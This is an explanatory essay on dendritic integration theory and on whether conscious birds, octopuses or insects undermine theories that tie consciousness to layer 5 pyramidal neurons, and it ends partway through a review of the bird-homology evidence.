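# Bird, cephalopod and insect consciousness as a challenge to theories based on layer 5 pyramidal neurons

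## Layer 5 pyramidal neurons, dendritic integration theory and the problem other animals pose

Dendritic integration theory (DIT) is a theory of consciousness that Jaan Aru, Mototaka Suzuki, Matthew Larkum and their colleagues have developed since about 2019. Most theories of consciousness in neuroscience concern large networks of brain areas, but DIT starts from one type of cell, the layer 5 pyramidal neuron, which is a large output cell of the mammalian cerebral cortex. According to the theory, a mammal is conscious while these cells can combine two streams of signals, one from the senses and one fed back from elsewhere in the brain. When the cells can no longer combine them, as under anaesthesia, the animal loses consciousness.

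Birds, octopuses and insects don't have a mammalian-type cortex, so they have no layer 5. Yet many researchers take the behaviour or brain activity of some of these animals as evidence of experience. Either these animals are not conscious, or consciousness does not require the layer 5 pyramidal neurons that dendritic integration theory (DIT) treats as central, or something in these animals' brains should count as the same kind of cell.

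### Experience, report and wakefulness

The dispute is about phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience, such as what it is like to see a blue sky or burn a finger. In *An integrative, multiscale view on neural theories of consciousness*, Storm, Klink and colleagues (2024) distinguish this from access consciousness, the availability of a content for reasoning, report and voluntary action. They allow that a content can be conscious in one sense but not the other. Someone in the middle of a dream has experiences but cannot report them at the time. Conversely, much sensory processing guides behaviour without any experience. On one of the theories that Storm and colleagues compare, a tennis player can hit the ball while still unaware of both the ball and the stroke.

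Wakefulness is also distinct from consciousness. People dream while asleep, and patients in a vegetative state open their eyes and go through daily cycles of waking and sleeping without showing any awareness. A bee that sorts rewarding flowers from empty ones is awake and uses information, but whether it experiences anything remains an open question.

### The cell and its two compartments

A neuron receives signals on its dendrites, the branches that spread out from the cell body, and sends brief electrical pulses, or spikes, down a fibre called the axon. In the textbook picture, a neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the sum passes a threshold. DIT depends on how layer 5 pyramidal neurons differ from this picture.

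Anatomists number the layers of the cortex from 1, at the surface, to 6. A layer 5 pyramidal neuron has its cell body deep in the cortex and two sets of dendrites. The basal dendrites surround the cell body. The apical dendrites rise on a single long trunk to layer 1, where they branch into a tuft. Suzuki and Aru (2025) point out in *Do psychic cells generate consciousness?* that this shape lets the cell collect signals from all six layers. Its axon runs to other parts of the cortex and out of the cortex to the thalamus (a relay and hub in the middle of the brain), the brainstem and the spinal cord. The title uses the name "psychic cells", which the anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal gave to pyramidal neurons in 1899.

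The basal and apical dendrites receive different kinds of input. Feedforward signals from the senses end mostly in the middle layers and reach the basal dendrites. Feedback signals from other areas of the cortex carry context and expectation, and end mostly near the surface, on the apical tuft. Larkum reports in *A cellular mechanism for cortical associations* that only about 10% of the inputs to layer 1 come from nearby neurons, and the rest come from long-range feedback connections.

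Feedback arriving this far from the cell body would have little effect if it only spread passively, because passive signals fade with distance along a dendrite. But researchers discovered a second site in the cell, near the top of the apical trunk, that can start its own spike. This calcium spike is slower and much longer than an ordinary spike (up to 50 milliseconds in tissue slices), and it drives the cell body to fire a burst of two to four ordinary spikes at about 200 per second.

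Input to the tuft rarely sets off a calcium spike alone. It needs help from the other end of the cell. When feedforward input makes the cell body fire, the spike also travels backwards up the trunk and makes the calcium zone easier to trigger. In the experiments that Larkum describes, current into the apical dendrite alone had almost no effect at the cell body, and current into the cell body alone produced one spike. Both together, within about 30 milliseconds, produced a burst. Larkum condenses this into a small set of rules. Let θA be the threshold of the apical zone and θB the lower threshold of the zone near the cell body:

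- input to the cell body above θB gives one spike;
- input to the apical zone above θA gives three spikes;
- once the cell body has fired a spike, θA drops to θA/2.

Suppose the apical threshold, θA, is 10 units and the feedback amounts to 6. Without sensory input, the cell does not fire. Enough sensory input for a single spike lowers the threshold to 5, below the feedback, and the cell fires three spikes instead of one. The burst in effect signals that sensory input and predictions from the rest of the brain have arrived together. Real input is noisier than these test pulses, but a little apical input still makes the cell respond much more steeply to input at its base.

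This mechanism requires activity in the apical dendrites to reach the cell body. Suzuki and Aru call the degree to which it does so dendro-somatic coupling, or dendritic coupling for short. Apical activity reliably produces spikes in a coupled cell but fades before reaching the cell body in a decoupled one.

### How the theory gets from a burst to consciousness

Francis Crick and Christof Koch suggested in 1994 that awareness might be linked to large layer 5 pyramidal cells that fire in bursts, though they called this "a very simplistic answer". Their suggestion lacked a mechanism to explain why these cells should matter, and dendritic integration theory (DIT) proposes one.

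1. Sensory signals reach the basal dendrites of a layer 5 pyramidal neuron and specify a content, such as an edge in the visual field or a touch on the skin.
2. Feedback from other parts of the brain reaches the apical dendrites of the same neuron and supplies context.
3. The higher-order thalamus controls whether the two compartments are coupled. These are the regions of the thalamus that take their input mostly from the cortex and project back to it widely, as opposed to those that relay signals from the eyes, ears and skin.
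4. If the compartments are coupled, the neuron combines the two streams and sends the result onward, including to the higher-order thalamus.
5. The higher-order thalamus returns the signal to large parts of the cortex, among them the apical dendrites where the loop began. Activity can now spread and sustain itself across the whole system, and this is the activity that DIT associates with consciousness.

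Layer 5 pyramidal neurons are part of two kinds of loop, one between areas of cortex and one between cortex and thalamus. Aru, Suzuki and colleagues (2019), in *Coupling the State and Contents of Consciousness*, use this to explain why the contents of consciousness depend on its state, such as waking, sleep or coma. Researchers had mostly studied the contents in the cortex and the states in the thalamus. If both depend on the same neurons, that would explain why people in a coma don't experience tastes.

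The loop also takes time, and Aru and colleagues use this delay to explain backward masking, in which a second image shown 50 to 100 milliseconds after a first can keep the first from being seen. On their account, the first image starts the loop, but by the time the signal has gone to the thalamus and back, early visual cortex is processing the second image, which benefits from the returning activity.

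The theory implies that much of the brain's work is unconscious. Aru and colleagues argue that any processing, in the cortex or below it, stays non-conscious if it does not involve layer 5 pyramidal neurons. Their examples are the cerebellum and the basal ganglia, which help to control movement. Only the results of these regions' computations can enter consciousness, and they do so through the cortex.

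Marvan, Polák and colleagues (2021) defend a closely related theory to DIT, apical amplification, which relies on the same cells. They do not think the contents of the two streams have to match, since the apical dendrites also receive input from places such as the amygdala, and that input carries nothing like a visual feature. In their view, apical input only strengthens the sensory signal and adds no content of its own. Both theories raise the same difficulty for animals without a cortex, but they would differ on what another kind of brain has to do to replace the missing cells.

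### The experiments it rests on most

Takahashi, Oertner and colleagues (2016), in *Active cortical dendrites modulate perception*, trained mice to lick for water when they felt a small deflection of a whisker. Some deflections were so faint that the mice detected them only part of the time. The researchers recorded calcium activity in the apical dendrites of layer 5 neurons in the patch of cortex that handles touch, and found that it was higher when a mouse noticed a faint touch than when it missed one of the same strength. Exciting the apical dendrites with light lowered the detection threshold, and suppressing them with drugs raised it. Exciting the dendrites also made the mice lick more often when nothing had touched the whisker.

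Aru and colleagues suggest that in the false alarms the mouse felt a touch that was not there, a reading they call "bold but highly plausible". But a mouse that had become readier to lick would also detect more faint touches and lick more often when there was no touch. The stimulation was in sensory cortex, which supports the first explanation. In a follow-up, *Active dendritic currents gate descending cortical outputs in perception*, Takahashi, Ebner and colleagues (2020) found that the link with detection lay largely in the layer 5 neurons that project out of the cortex, rather than in those that project to other cortical areas. This result is consistent with both explanations, because DIT needs the cells that project out of the cortex for its loop through the thalamus, but the same class of cells also sends signals to regions that control movement.

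Marvan and colleagues point out that the result bears on consciousness only to the extent that the mouse's behaviour depends on conscious perception. The same caveat applies to the computer model in *A burst-dependent thalamocortical substrate for perceptual awareness* (Whyte, Müller and colleagues, 2025), which consists of simulated layer 5 cells, inhibitory cells and thalamic cells. The model reproduces the shifts in threshold, including the one that follows when researchers silence the higher-order thalamus. In the model, inhibiting the apical dendrites dulls detection by keeping them further from a calcium spike, while inhibiting the thalamus does so mainly by making signals less likely to pass between the compartments. "Awareness" in these simulations means that the number of spikes in the second after a touch exceeds a set criterion, which is a reasonable stand-in for detection but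 not a measure of experience.

The theory's other main support comes from research on loss of consciousness. Suzuki and Larkum (2020), in *General anesthesia decouples cortical pyramidal neurons*, investigated why anaesthetics disrupt feedback in the brain but leave feedforward signals fairly intact. They used a tiny optical probe to stimulate only the far ends of the apical dendrites in mice, imitating feedback, and recorded what arrived at the cell body, as Suzuki and Aru recount. In awake mice the cell body fired promptly. Under anaesthesia it fired little or not at all, whether the anaesthetic was isoflurane, urethane or a mixture of ketamine and xylazine. Silencing the higher-order thalamus in awake mice had the same effect, as did blocking two types of receptor on the neurons, one for glutamate and one for acetylcholine.

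Chemically different drugs thus cause the same change in one cell type, and most theories of consciousness lack evidence this specific. Consistent with this, Bharioke, Munz and colleagues (2022) later found, in *General anesthesia globally synchronizes activity selectively in layer 5 cortical pyramidal neurons*, that various anaesthetics synchronize the spontaneous activity of these neurons across the mouse cortex, but not that of any other type of cortical cell. Suzuki and Aru also cite signs of decoupling in dreamless sleep, when the apical dendrites follow a characteristic brain rhythm and the cell bodies do not.

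The anaesthesia experiments do not establish whether decoupling causes the loss of consciousness or is one of several changes that occur together. In the thalamic experiment, cells in one region could decouple while a mouse was still awake. Proponents can answer that the mouse would lose only some contents of consciousness, but it is not yet known whether the gate works region by region. The findings also may not apply to people. Aru and colleagues admit that little is known about human layer 5 neurons, whose two compartments seem to be more isolated from each other than those of rats.

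### Three claims that cannot all be true

The evidence so far comes from mammals, all of which have the cells in question. The trouble starts when one asks about everything else. Consider these claims:

1. Consciousness requires layer 5 pyramidal neurons.
2. Birds, cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish) and insects have no layer 5 pyramidal neurons.
3. Some birds, cephalopods or insects are conscious.

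A fair number of people find each of these three claims plausible: consciousness requires layer 5 pyramidal neurons, crows have none, and crows are conscious. But any two of them rule out the third. If crows are conscious without these neurons, for example, consciousness does not require them.

A defender of DIT can deny that consciousness requires layer 5 pyramidal neurons. This gives up little if DIT is read as a theory of how mammals come to be conscious. Proponents differ in how strongly they state the theory; Storm and colleagues, for instance, write of "mammalian consciousness". The experiments give this narrower reading some support, because they show that a brain built around these cells works badly when the cells decouple but provide no evidence about brains built in other ways. A bolder version holds that consciousness depends on the function these cells perform, and that different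 structures can perform it. This is an instance of multiple realizability, the thesis that one kind of mental state can be produced by different kinds of physical structure.

Evidence from mammals also challenges the requirement. Suzuki and Aru concede that cats and rats without a cortex behave, with minor exceptions, like intact ones, and that epileptic patients stay conscious after surgeons remove large parts of the cortex. They reply that there are several levels of conscious state and that some of them probably need the cortex. This is reasonable, but it is a weaker claim than the one in the list. If a rat with no cortex feels anything, the requirement is false regardless of the evidence from birds.

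Defenders of these theories could also reply that other animals do have the cells. This is false if "layer 5" is taken literally, since it refers to a location in the mammalian cortex, but it could be true if the term picks out a type of cell by its ancestry, genes or connections. Birds and mammals share an ancestor that already had a pallium, the upper part of the forebrain from which the cortex develops, so birds might have inherited a version of the same cell and have it in a different part of the brain. This is not possible for octopuses and insects, whose brains evolved separately from those of vertebrates. At most, they could have cells that evolved a similar function independently, and counting those as the same cells would replace the requirement for a particular cell type with a functional requirement.

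The remaining option is to deny that any of these animals is conscious. This is the most demanding of the three in one respect, because a single conscious species in any of the groups would refute it. The answer can also differ between groups. Someone could consistently hold that crows have the cells the theory requires under another name, that octopuses are conscious by some other means, and that bees feel nothing.

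### Markers of consciousness

Nobody observes another creature's experience directly, so researchers rely on markers, which are behaviours or brain responses that they take as evidence of experience, though not as proof. Doctors need markers for people too, because a patient who cannot move or speak may still be conscious.

Storm and colleagues describe two tests of consciousness that differ in how often they miss conscious people. The P3b is an electrical response that follows an unexpected break in a pattern of sounds. Only people who are aware of the sounds show it, so its presence is evidence of consciousness. But many conscious patients and some conscious healthy people don't show it, so its absence doesn't establish that someone is unconscious. The perturbational complexity index requires no sound or task. Researchers stimulate the cortex directly, usually with a magnetic pulse, and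 measure how complex the resulting activity is. The activity spreads widely and varies from place to place in waking people, but stays local and simple in dreamless sleep. The index detects consciousness in many patients whom the P3b would miss.

Theories of consciousness are tested mainly on people, who can say what they experienced. Birds and bees can't, so researchers must argue from similarities between their brains and ours. For example, the activity of some neurons in a crow's forebrain matches whether the crow reports seeing a faint light, rather than whether the light was shown. How much such a similarity counts as evidence of consciousness depends on what else the two brains need to have in common, which is what researchers dispute.

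The same uncertainty also affects the evidence for DIT. A mouse that licks when it feels a whisker move has not reported its experience. Proponents of the theory treat the lick as a sign of conscious perception, and they are probably right to do so. But a critic who dismisses a crow's trained response as mere behaviour has to explain why the mouse's should count. The obvious explanation is that the mouse has a cortex like ours, but this assumes that a cortex is what matters for consciousness.

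## How much the theory claims about animals without a cortex

A conscious crow would refute DIT only if DIT applies to crows. Its proponents often write that consciousness "requires" or "depends on" layer 5 pyramidal neurons, without specifying which animals they mean. This is harmless in a paper about mice and people, which all have these cells. But a reader who takes the claim as a general law will conclude that no bird is conscious.

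### Four readings of the theory

The claim can be that layer 5 pyramidal neurons correlate with consciousness or that consciousness requires them, and it can cover only mammals or every creature. The table shows what would follow for each of these four versions if a crow turned out to be conscious without having these neurons.

| Reading | What it claims | If such a crow is conscious |
|---|---|---|
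| Correlational | In mammals, dendritic coupling and consciousness tend to come and go together | No conflict |
| Mammalian | No mammal is conscious unless its layer 5 pyramidal neurons are coupled | No conflict |
| Strong | No creature of any kind is conscious without coupled layer 5 pyramidal neurons | The reading is false |
| Functional | No creature is conscious unless something in it does the job that coupling does in mammals | The reading survives only if something in the crow's brain does that job |

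Only the strong reading directly contradicts the claim that crows are conscious. The correlational and mammalian readings imply nothing about birds, so someone who holds either can accept or deny that crows are conscious.

On the functional reading, if crows are conscious, their brains should contain something that does what coupling does in ours. A thorough search that found nothing would count against this reading, and a successful one would support it in a way that no experiment on mammals could. How strict this test is depends on how coupling's function is described. Almost any nervous system would pass if the function were just "combining two streams of signals". But if the description mentions calcium spikes in the apical dendrites of layer 5 cells, the functional reading becomes the same as the strong one.

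The idea began as a proposed correlation between awareness and the activity of bursting layer 5 cells. In the 1994 remark that Suzuki and Aru quote, Crick and Koch said it would be "marvelous" if this were true. They did not suggest that an animal without such cells would be unaware.

Some of the evidence for DIT is also purely correlational. Aru and colleagues describe an experiment in which Murayama and Larkum blew puffs of air at the hind legs of rats and measured the response in the apical dendrites of layer 5 neurons. The response was four times as strong in rats that were quietly awake as in anaesthetized ones. When the rat moved its leg, which may mean that it had felt the puff, the response was fourteen times as strong. These results don't show that a rat whose dendrites didn't respond would have felt nothing.

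### What the theory's authors have written

The strongest wording is the 2019 claim by Aru and colleagues that all cortical and subcortical processing without layer 5 pyramidal neurons stays non-conscious. Taken on its own, this covers everything that happens in a crow's brain. But "cortical" and "subcortical" are terms for parts of a brain that has a cortex, and the paper's examples, the cerebellum and the basal ganglia, are parts of a mammal's brain that work alongside layer 5 cells. Aru and colleagues were explaining why a conscious person is unaware of most of what their own brain does, and in the abstract they make the prediction only for processing in the cortex. All of this fits a reading in which the claim is only about mammals, and their argument doesn't depend on extending it to animals without a cortex.

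Bachmann, Suzuki and Aru (2020), in *Dendritic integration theory*, explicitly assume that the basic biology of consciousness follows a similar evolutionary blueprint in humans and other mammals. They use this assumption to justify investigating human consciousness by studying animals with similar brain structures. Later in the paper they claim that conscious perception "requires" the loop between the two compartments of layer 5 neurons and the thalamus. They do not repeat the restriction to mammals there, but it is reasonable to think it still applies, because without assuming a shared blueprint they would have no grounds for applying results from mice even to people.

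In their 2025 review, Suzuki and Aru locate the requirement more precisely. They propose that the "switch of consciousness" consists of metabotropic receptors on the apical dendrites. These receptors set off chemical changes inside the cell instead of directly opening a channel in its membrane. All the evidence they review comes from mammals, so the proposal may apply only to mammalian brains, although it sounds like a claim about consciousness in general. Neither this review nor the paper by Bachmann and colleagues discusses birds or invertebrates.

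Aru, Larkum and Shine (2023) give the clearest statement of the theory's scope in *The feasibility of artificial consciousness through the lens of neuroscience*, a paper about language models. They hold that very specific architectural principles are responsible for "mammalian consciousness", but say they are not arguing that only the mammalian brain's architecture can support consciousness, and they refer readers to other work on non-mammals. They add that many of the large-scale features that seem important for experience are widespread in evolution, reaching back "even to invertebrates". Aru and Larkum are among the main developers of DIT, and both co-wrote the review by Storm and colleagues that presents it as a theory of mammalian consciousness.

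So the theory's developers do not defend the strong reading, and two of them have expressly declined to argue for it. They have not adopted the functional reading either. They allow that other architectures might support consciousness, but they have not said what those architectures would need.

The strong reading is easier to find in papers that argue against it. In *Consciousness without cortex*, Nieder (2021) reviews experiments on people and monkeys and concludes that they tie consciousness closely to the mammalian cortex "and even its specific types of neurons". For the claim about neuron types, he cites the 2020 paper in which Aru, Suzuki and Larkum first presented DIT. He then sets out two hypotheses. The first is that experience requires a cortex, so no non-mammal has experiences. The second is that the cortex is one of several structures that can produce experience. Nieder argues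 for the second, based on recordings from crows.

Nieder cites the DIT paper for an association between consciousness and certain cells, not for the hypothesis that consciousness requires a cortex. A reader could easily confuse the two claims, since one directly follows the other. If his interpretation of the crow recordings is right, they refute that hypothesis, and with it the strong reading of DIT, but they don't count against the mammalian reading.

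The ambiguity persists in more recent writing. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*, a 2026 review of anaesthesia, summarises models on which conscious perception "requires" effective communication between basal and apical signals. The review is about brains with a cortex, so the sentence is reasonable in context, but someone could quote it to argue that bees are not conscious.

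### What experiments on mammals can establish

Suppose a mechanic has only ever worked on petrol cars, where a spark plug ignites the fuel. The engine stops when the mechanic pulls the leads off the plugs, cuts the power to the ignition coil or soaks the plugs in water, and each time it runs again once the spark returns. The mechanic can fairly conclude that these engines need a spark.

A diesel engine has no spark plugs. It compresses air until the air is hot enough to ignite the fuel. A mechanic who tested only petrol cars could not have learned from those tests that some engines work without spark plugs, however careful the tests were and however many makes of car they covered.

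The anaesthesia experiments have the same structure. Several chemically different drugs all stop apical signals from reaching the cell body, and the animal loses consciousness. This is good evidence that these signals are important to how a mammal's brain stays conscious. But the experiments compare two states of one kind of brain, so they provide no evidence about whether consciousness in a differently built brain depends on the same mechanism.

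Evidence for the mammalian reading is also evidence for the strong one, but only in a limited sense. Suppose that, before seeing any experiments, someone gives a probability of 10% to the strong reading, 30% to coupling being necessary in mammals but not in all creatures, and 60% to its not being necessary even in mammals. If experiments then ruled out the last possibility completely, which is more than they have done, the first two would rise to 25% and 75%. A requirement confined to mammals would still be three times as likely as the strong reading. Results in mice can't change that ratio, because both readings predict the same results there.

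Scientists often generalize from varied samples to cases they haven't studied. Biologists, for example, concluded that all animals are made of cells without examining every species. Mammals, however, are not a varied sample for testing this theory. Phillips, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular psychology*, see grounds for thinking that evolution has conserved pyramidal cells of this kind throughout the mammals. If so, findings in mice, monkeys and humans are not fully independent confirmations of the theory.

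Variation among mammals can show that a seemingly essential feature of the brain is unnecessary for consciousness. Pennartz and colleagues (2019), in *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines*, give an example from smell. Signals from the eyes, ears and skin pass through a relay in the thalamus and arrive in layer 4 of the cortex. Smell seems to need neither the relay nor layer 4, yet people are conscious of smells. Pennartz and colleagues suggest that the layered arrangement of the cortex, which birds lack, may likewise be inessential. The example doesn't bear directly on DIT, because the theory depends on layer 5 and the higher-order thalamus, not on layer 4 or the sensory relays.

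Twenty years after Koch's remark about layer 5 cells, he and Tononi judged it unlikely that neural signatures of consciousness that work in humans and other mammals would apply to invertebrates (Tononi and Koch, 2014, in *Consciousness*). They ask whether the central complex, a structure in the middle of a bee's brain, is more like the cerebellum or the cortex with respect to experience. Researchers can compare the cerebellum and cortex in mammals because damage to each affects experience differently, but they have no comparable way to classify the parts of a bee's brain.

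Even if the theory is limited to mammals, it goes beyond the present evidence. It implies that a mammal would be unconscious if all its layer 5 neurons were decoupled, whatever else its brain was doing. Testing this directly would require decoupling these neurons throughout the cortex of an otherwise awake animal. So far, researchers have decoupled them either in one region of an awake mouse's cortex or throughout the cortex with anaesthetics, which also have many other effects.

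It would also be hard to know what had happened to the animal's consciousness. Bachmann and colleagues discuss an experiment in which Pal and colleagues stimulated the prefrontal cortex of anaesthetized rats. Activating the acetylcholine system there restored some movement and the reflex by which a rat turns itself upright. Activating the noradrenaline system made the brain's electrical activity look equally awake, but the rats did not get up. Bachmann and colleagues point out that either group could be the one that regained consciousness. The obvious interpretation is that the first group did, but those rats might have been moving without experiencing anything, and the second group might have regained some sensitivity while unable to move.

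### From a mammalian requirement to a function

The mammalian reading fits the authors' statements best, but it is hard to hold without moving to another reading, because it leaves unexplained why coupling would make a mammal conscious. Coupling may matter because of the effect that coupled cells have on the rest of the brain. If so, another mechanism with the same effect should work equally well, which is the functional reading. Or coupling may matter because of something about these particular cells that nothing else could replace, which leads to the strong reading.

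Proponents mostly give explanations of the first kind. In DIT, coupling matters because it lets activity spread through the thalamus and cortex. Suzuki and Aru suggest that coupling could also be the cellular mechanism behind other theories. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that a content becomes conscious when a sudden surge of activity, called ignition, broadcasts it across the brain, and they suggest that coupling could control whether ignition happens. Recurrent processing theory holds that consciousness depends on later stages of processing feeding back to earlier ones, and they suggest that coupling could control how much influence this feedback has. But if this is why coupling matters, a brain that achieved ignition or controlled its feedback in some other way would lack nothing essential.

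This may be why researchers who study birds have found other theories easier to work with. In *Conscious birds*, Maldarelli and Güntürkün (2025) compare evidence from birds with global neuronal workspace theory, recurrent processing theory and integrated information theory, which links consciousness to how strongly the parts of a system act on one another as a whole. They find that the bird brain's anatomy and physiology seem to meet the requirements of the first two, but they think it is too early for a strong conclusion. DIT is not among the three. Researchers can look for broadcasting or feedback in a brain of any shape, but birds are thought to lack the cell that DIT is about, so bird researchers have nothing to look for until someone specifies the cell's function.

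Aru and colleagues, the same proponents who decline the strong reading, also give a serious reason to hesitate before settling on a function. In their 2023 paper, they suggest that current ideas such as broadcasting, feedback and even dendritic integration may be too simple. Computer models of the brain usually leave out what happens inside each neuron. This is reasonable if consciousness arises from the interactions between neurons, but they write that we do not know whether it does. If processes inside the cell matter too, the function of coupling may be much more specific than "controlling feedback", and fewer structures could perform it. This counts less against crows than it may seem, because their neurons are living cells with much of the same internal machinery as mammalian neurons.

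Apical amplification theory is closer to a functional account, although its stated scope is narrower. In *Apical amplification*, Marvan, Polák and colleagues (2021) propose that the brain first identifies what is in front of the animal unconsciously, and that this content becomes conscious only if apical input amplifies it enough. The theory concerns cells in the neocortex, the six-layered cortex of mammals. They limit it to perception, leaving emotion, thought and dreams for later. They describe amplification as necessary for the network activity that makes up "our full-blown human perceptual experience", which is a claim about people. They call the theory complementary to DIT, and a conscious crow would be no more of a problem for it than for the mammalian reading of DIT.

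Two features of the theory make it easier to extend to other animals. First, its definition of amplification does not mention any type of cell. One input amplifies another if it strengthens the transmission of information about the other while transmitting little or no information about itself. In principle, a bird's neuron could meet this definition, or a circuit of several neurons could. Second, a cell qualifies because of how it works, and its layer is only a rough guide to that. Marvan and colleagues do not restrict the mechanism to layer 5. They assume that some pyramidal cells in layers 2 and 3 also integrate signals at two points, and they say that the full extent of this class is unknown. Some layer 5 cells may not qualify. According to Phillips and colleagues, apical input in the rat's visual cortex can act as an amplifier only if the trunk of the dendrite is at least about half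 a millimetre long.

Marvan and colleagues end by calling the consequences of embodying conscious information processing in silicon "at present unimaginable". They say this in passing, not as an argument, but it is inconsistent with the strong reading, because a silicon device has no pyramidal neurons.

Phillips and Bachmann, who worked on the 2021 paper, later listed birds among the outstanding questions in *Cellular psychology*. With their colleagues, they ask whether cognitive abilities in species without a six-layered cortex, "such as birds or reptiles", also depend on context-sensitive cells, which respond to their main input differently depending on activity elsewhere in the brain. They do not ask the same about experience, and they offer no answer. The most direct test would be to record from several points on a single bird neuron at once and see whether input to one part amplifies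 the response to input at another. The technique is so difficult that researchers do not yet know which pyramidal cells in mammals work this way.

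## Whether birds have cells that match layer 5 pyramidal neurons

Birds have no layer 5, but some of their neurons carry signals from the pallium to the thalamus and brainstem, as many layer 5 neurons do in mammals. Since the 1960s, some anatomists have argued that these bird and mammal neurons are the same cell type in different locations.

Structures in two species can be "the same" in two senses. They are homologous if they descend from one structure in a common ancestor, and convergent if they evolved separately and came to resemble each other, usually because they do similar work. Bird and bat wings are homologous as limbs, because both groups inherited their forelimbs from a common ancestor, but convergent as wings, because that ancestor could not fly and each group evolved wings independently. In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different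 developmental mechanisms* (2025), the biologist Marco Grillo compares the brain circuits of birds and mammals to these wings, because the circuits seem to work alike although they develop very differently in embryos.

Only a homologous cell would help a defender of the strong reading, and even a homologous cell may not do the same job. A whale's flipper, for example, is homologous to a bat's wing, but the whale uses it to steer in water.

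### How the bird pallium is built

Most of the pallium becomes a layered sheet in mammals, but in birds most of it consists of clusters of neurons. The uppermost part of the bird pallium is the hyperpallium. Anatomists divide the large mass below it, the dorsal ventricular ridge, into the mesopallium, the nidopallium and the arcopallium. The nidopallium caudolaterale (NCL), which plays a role like that of our prefrontal cortex, is at the back of the nidopallium.

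Information nevertheless takes a similar route through bird and mammal brains. *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, 2025) describes a circuit in which input neurons receive signals from the thalamus, internal neurons combine them, and output neurons send the result out of the pallium. Birds have one such circuit in the dorsal ventricular ridge and another in the hyperpallium.

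| Station | Mammalian cortex | Dorsal ventricular ridge (visual circuit) | Hyperpallium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input from the thalamus | Layer 4 | Entopallium | Intercalated part |
| Internal processing | Layers 2 and 3 | Dorsal nidopallium | Middle parts |
| Output from the pallium | Layers 5 and 6 | Arcopallium | Apical part |

The table simplifies both brains. For example, some layer 5 neurons project only to other parts of the cortex, and the mesopallium also does internal processing. But the table shows two places to look for a bird version of the layer 5 neuron, the arcopallium and the apical part of the hyperpallium.

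The hyperpallium and the ridge have different origins in the embryo. The embryonic pallium has the same main regions in mammals, birds and reptiles. The mammalian cortex and the hyperpallium both grow from the dorsal region. The excitatory neurons of the nidopallium and arcopallium come from the ventral region, which in mammals produces mostly the cortex for smell and part of the amygdala. The hyperpallium is therefore the closest relative of the mammalian cortex by embryonic origin, although anatomists who judged by wiring usually favoured the ridge.

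Birds also pack their neurons densely. Olkowicz and colleagues (2016), in *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain*, found that a parrot or songbird typically has about double the number of neurons of a primate whose brain weighs the same. Parrots and corvids (the crow family) have an unusually large share of these neurons in the pallium. Large-brained parrots and corvids have at least as many forebrain neurons as primates with much bigger brains.

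This removes an old reason for thinking that birds' brains are too small for complex minds, but it doesn't show that birds have a matching cell type. It might even make one less likely, because densely packed cells are probably smaller, and in the rat's visual cortex apical input can amplify only if the dendrite's trunk is long enough.

### The evidence for a match

Researchers first matched the arcopallium with layer 5 because of its wiring. Dugas-Ford, Rowell and Ragsdale (2012), in *Cell-type homologies and the origins of the neocortex*, looked for molecular evidence. They chose genes that mark a particular layer of the cortex in both rodents and carnivores, then checked where birds and reptiles use the same genes. According to the review *Neural progenitors, patterning and ecology in neocortical origins*, layer 4 markers were found in the bird areas that receive input from the thalamus,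 and the layer 5 marker Er81 was found in the hyperpallium and the arcopallium, the two areas that contain the output neurons. Dugas-Ford and colleagues concluded that mammals, birds and reptiles all have the same input and output cells, but that these are arranged in layers in mammals, in clusters in birds and in separate areas of cortex in reptiles.

According to the review, these results also fit a rival hypothesis that only the hyperpallium corresponds to the mammalian cortex. The hyperpallium has its own input and output cells, so it alone could match both types in the cortex. The similar cells in the ridge would then have no counterpart in the mammalian cortex.

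A few marker genes can mislead, and later researchers compared the activity of many genes at once in individual cells. Much of this work is on songbirds, which have specialised brain areas for song. One of these areas, HVC (the letters are its full name), is in the nidopallium. It sends signals to RA, the robust nucleus of the arcopallium, whose neurons project to the brainstem areas that control the vocal organ and breathing. Colquitt, Merullo and colleagues (2021), in *Cellular transcriptomics reveals evolutionary identities of songbird vocal circuits*, sequenced RNA from HVC and RA cells in two finch species. They found three types of output neuron in RA, all of which resembled the layer 5 neurons in mice that project out of the cortex.

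*Convergent gene expression highlights shared vocal motor microcircuitry in songbirds and humans* (2022) reports that about 350 genes have similar specialised activity in the two song areas and in the part of the human cortex that controls the larynx. RA's output neurons matched human output neurons in layer 5. But songbirds and humans both learn sounds by imitation, and the title describes the similarity as convergent. If vocal learning produced the match, there is no reason to expect it in a pigeon, or in parts of a crow's brain not involved in calls.

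The layout of nerve fibres is also similar. Maldarelli and Güntürkün describe a 2020 study in which Stacho and colleagues used polarized light imaging, which shows the direction of fibres, and tracers that follow local connections. The study found that fibres in the sensory areas of the bird pallium run both horizontally and vertically, forming something like the layers and columns of a cortex, with the same small circuit repeating across the area. Anatomists had long thought that these areas had no such pattern.

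The NCL, like HVC and RA, is an ordinary cluster of neurons without this arrangement. The neurons whose activity matches what a crow reports seeing are in the NCL, so finding a cortex-like arrangement elsewhere in the bird's brain does not reconcile conscious crows with the strong reading. Maldarelli and Güntürkün instead conclude that if birds are conscious and the NCL is involved, consciousness can probably arise without layers.

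DIT doesn't require layers, but in mammals they help bring feedback and sensory signals to opposite ends of the same neuron. A neuron in a cluster can't rely on layers, but it could still keep the two kinds of signal apart if each kind of incoming fibre connected only to certain branches. Something other than the layout would then have to guide the fibres to those branches. Imaging of fibres can't show whether this happens, or how a signal behaves inside a dendrite.

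### The evidence for separate origins

If the output neurons of the arcopallium descend from the same ancestral cells as those of layers 5 and 6, they should express most of the genes that mark those layers. Fujita, Aoki and colleagues (2019), in *The chick pallium displays divergent expression patterns of chick orthologues*, tested six such genes in day-old chicks. Two were strongly active in the arcopallium, but both are markers of layer 6. Of the two genes specific to layer 5, one was most active in areas that receive sensory input and the other in the mesopallium, whose neurons project mostly within the pallium. Fujita and colleagues conclude that birds and mammals have probably not conserved these cell types.

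Their test assumes that a cell type has kept its marker genes over the roughly 320 million years since birds and mammals last shared an ancestor. A gene could become more active in other cells over that time without the original cell type disappearing. For instance, one of the layer 5 markers encodes part of the internal scaffolding of nerve fibres and tends to be active in heavily insulated neurons, so its activity in chicks may reflect insulation more than shared ancestry with layer 5 cells. The hyperpallium could also still contain matching cells, since all six genes were active there.

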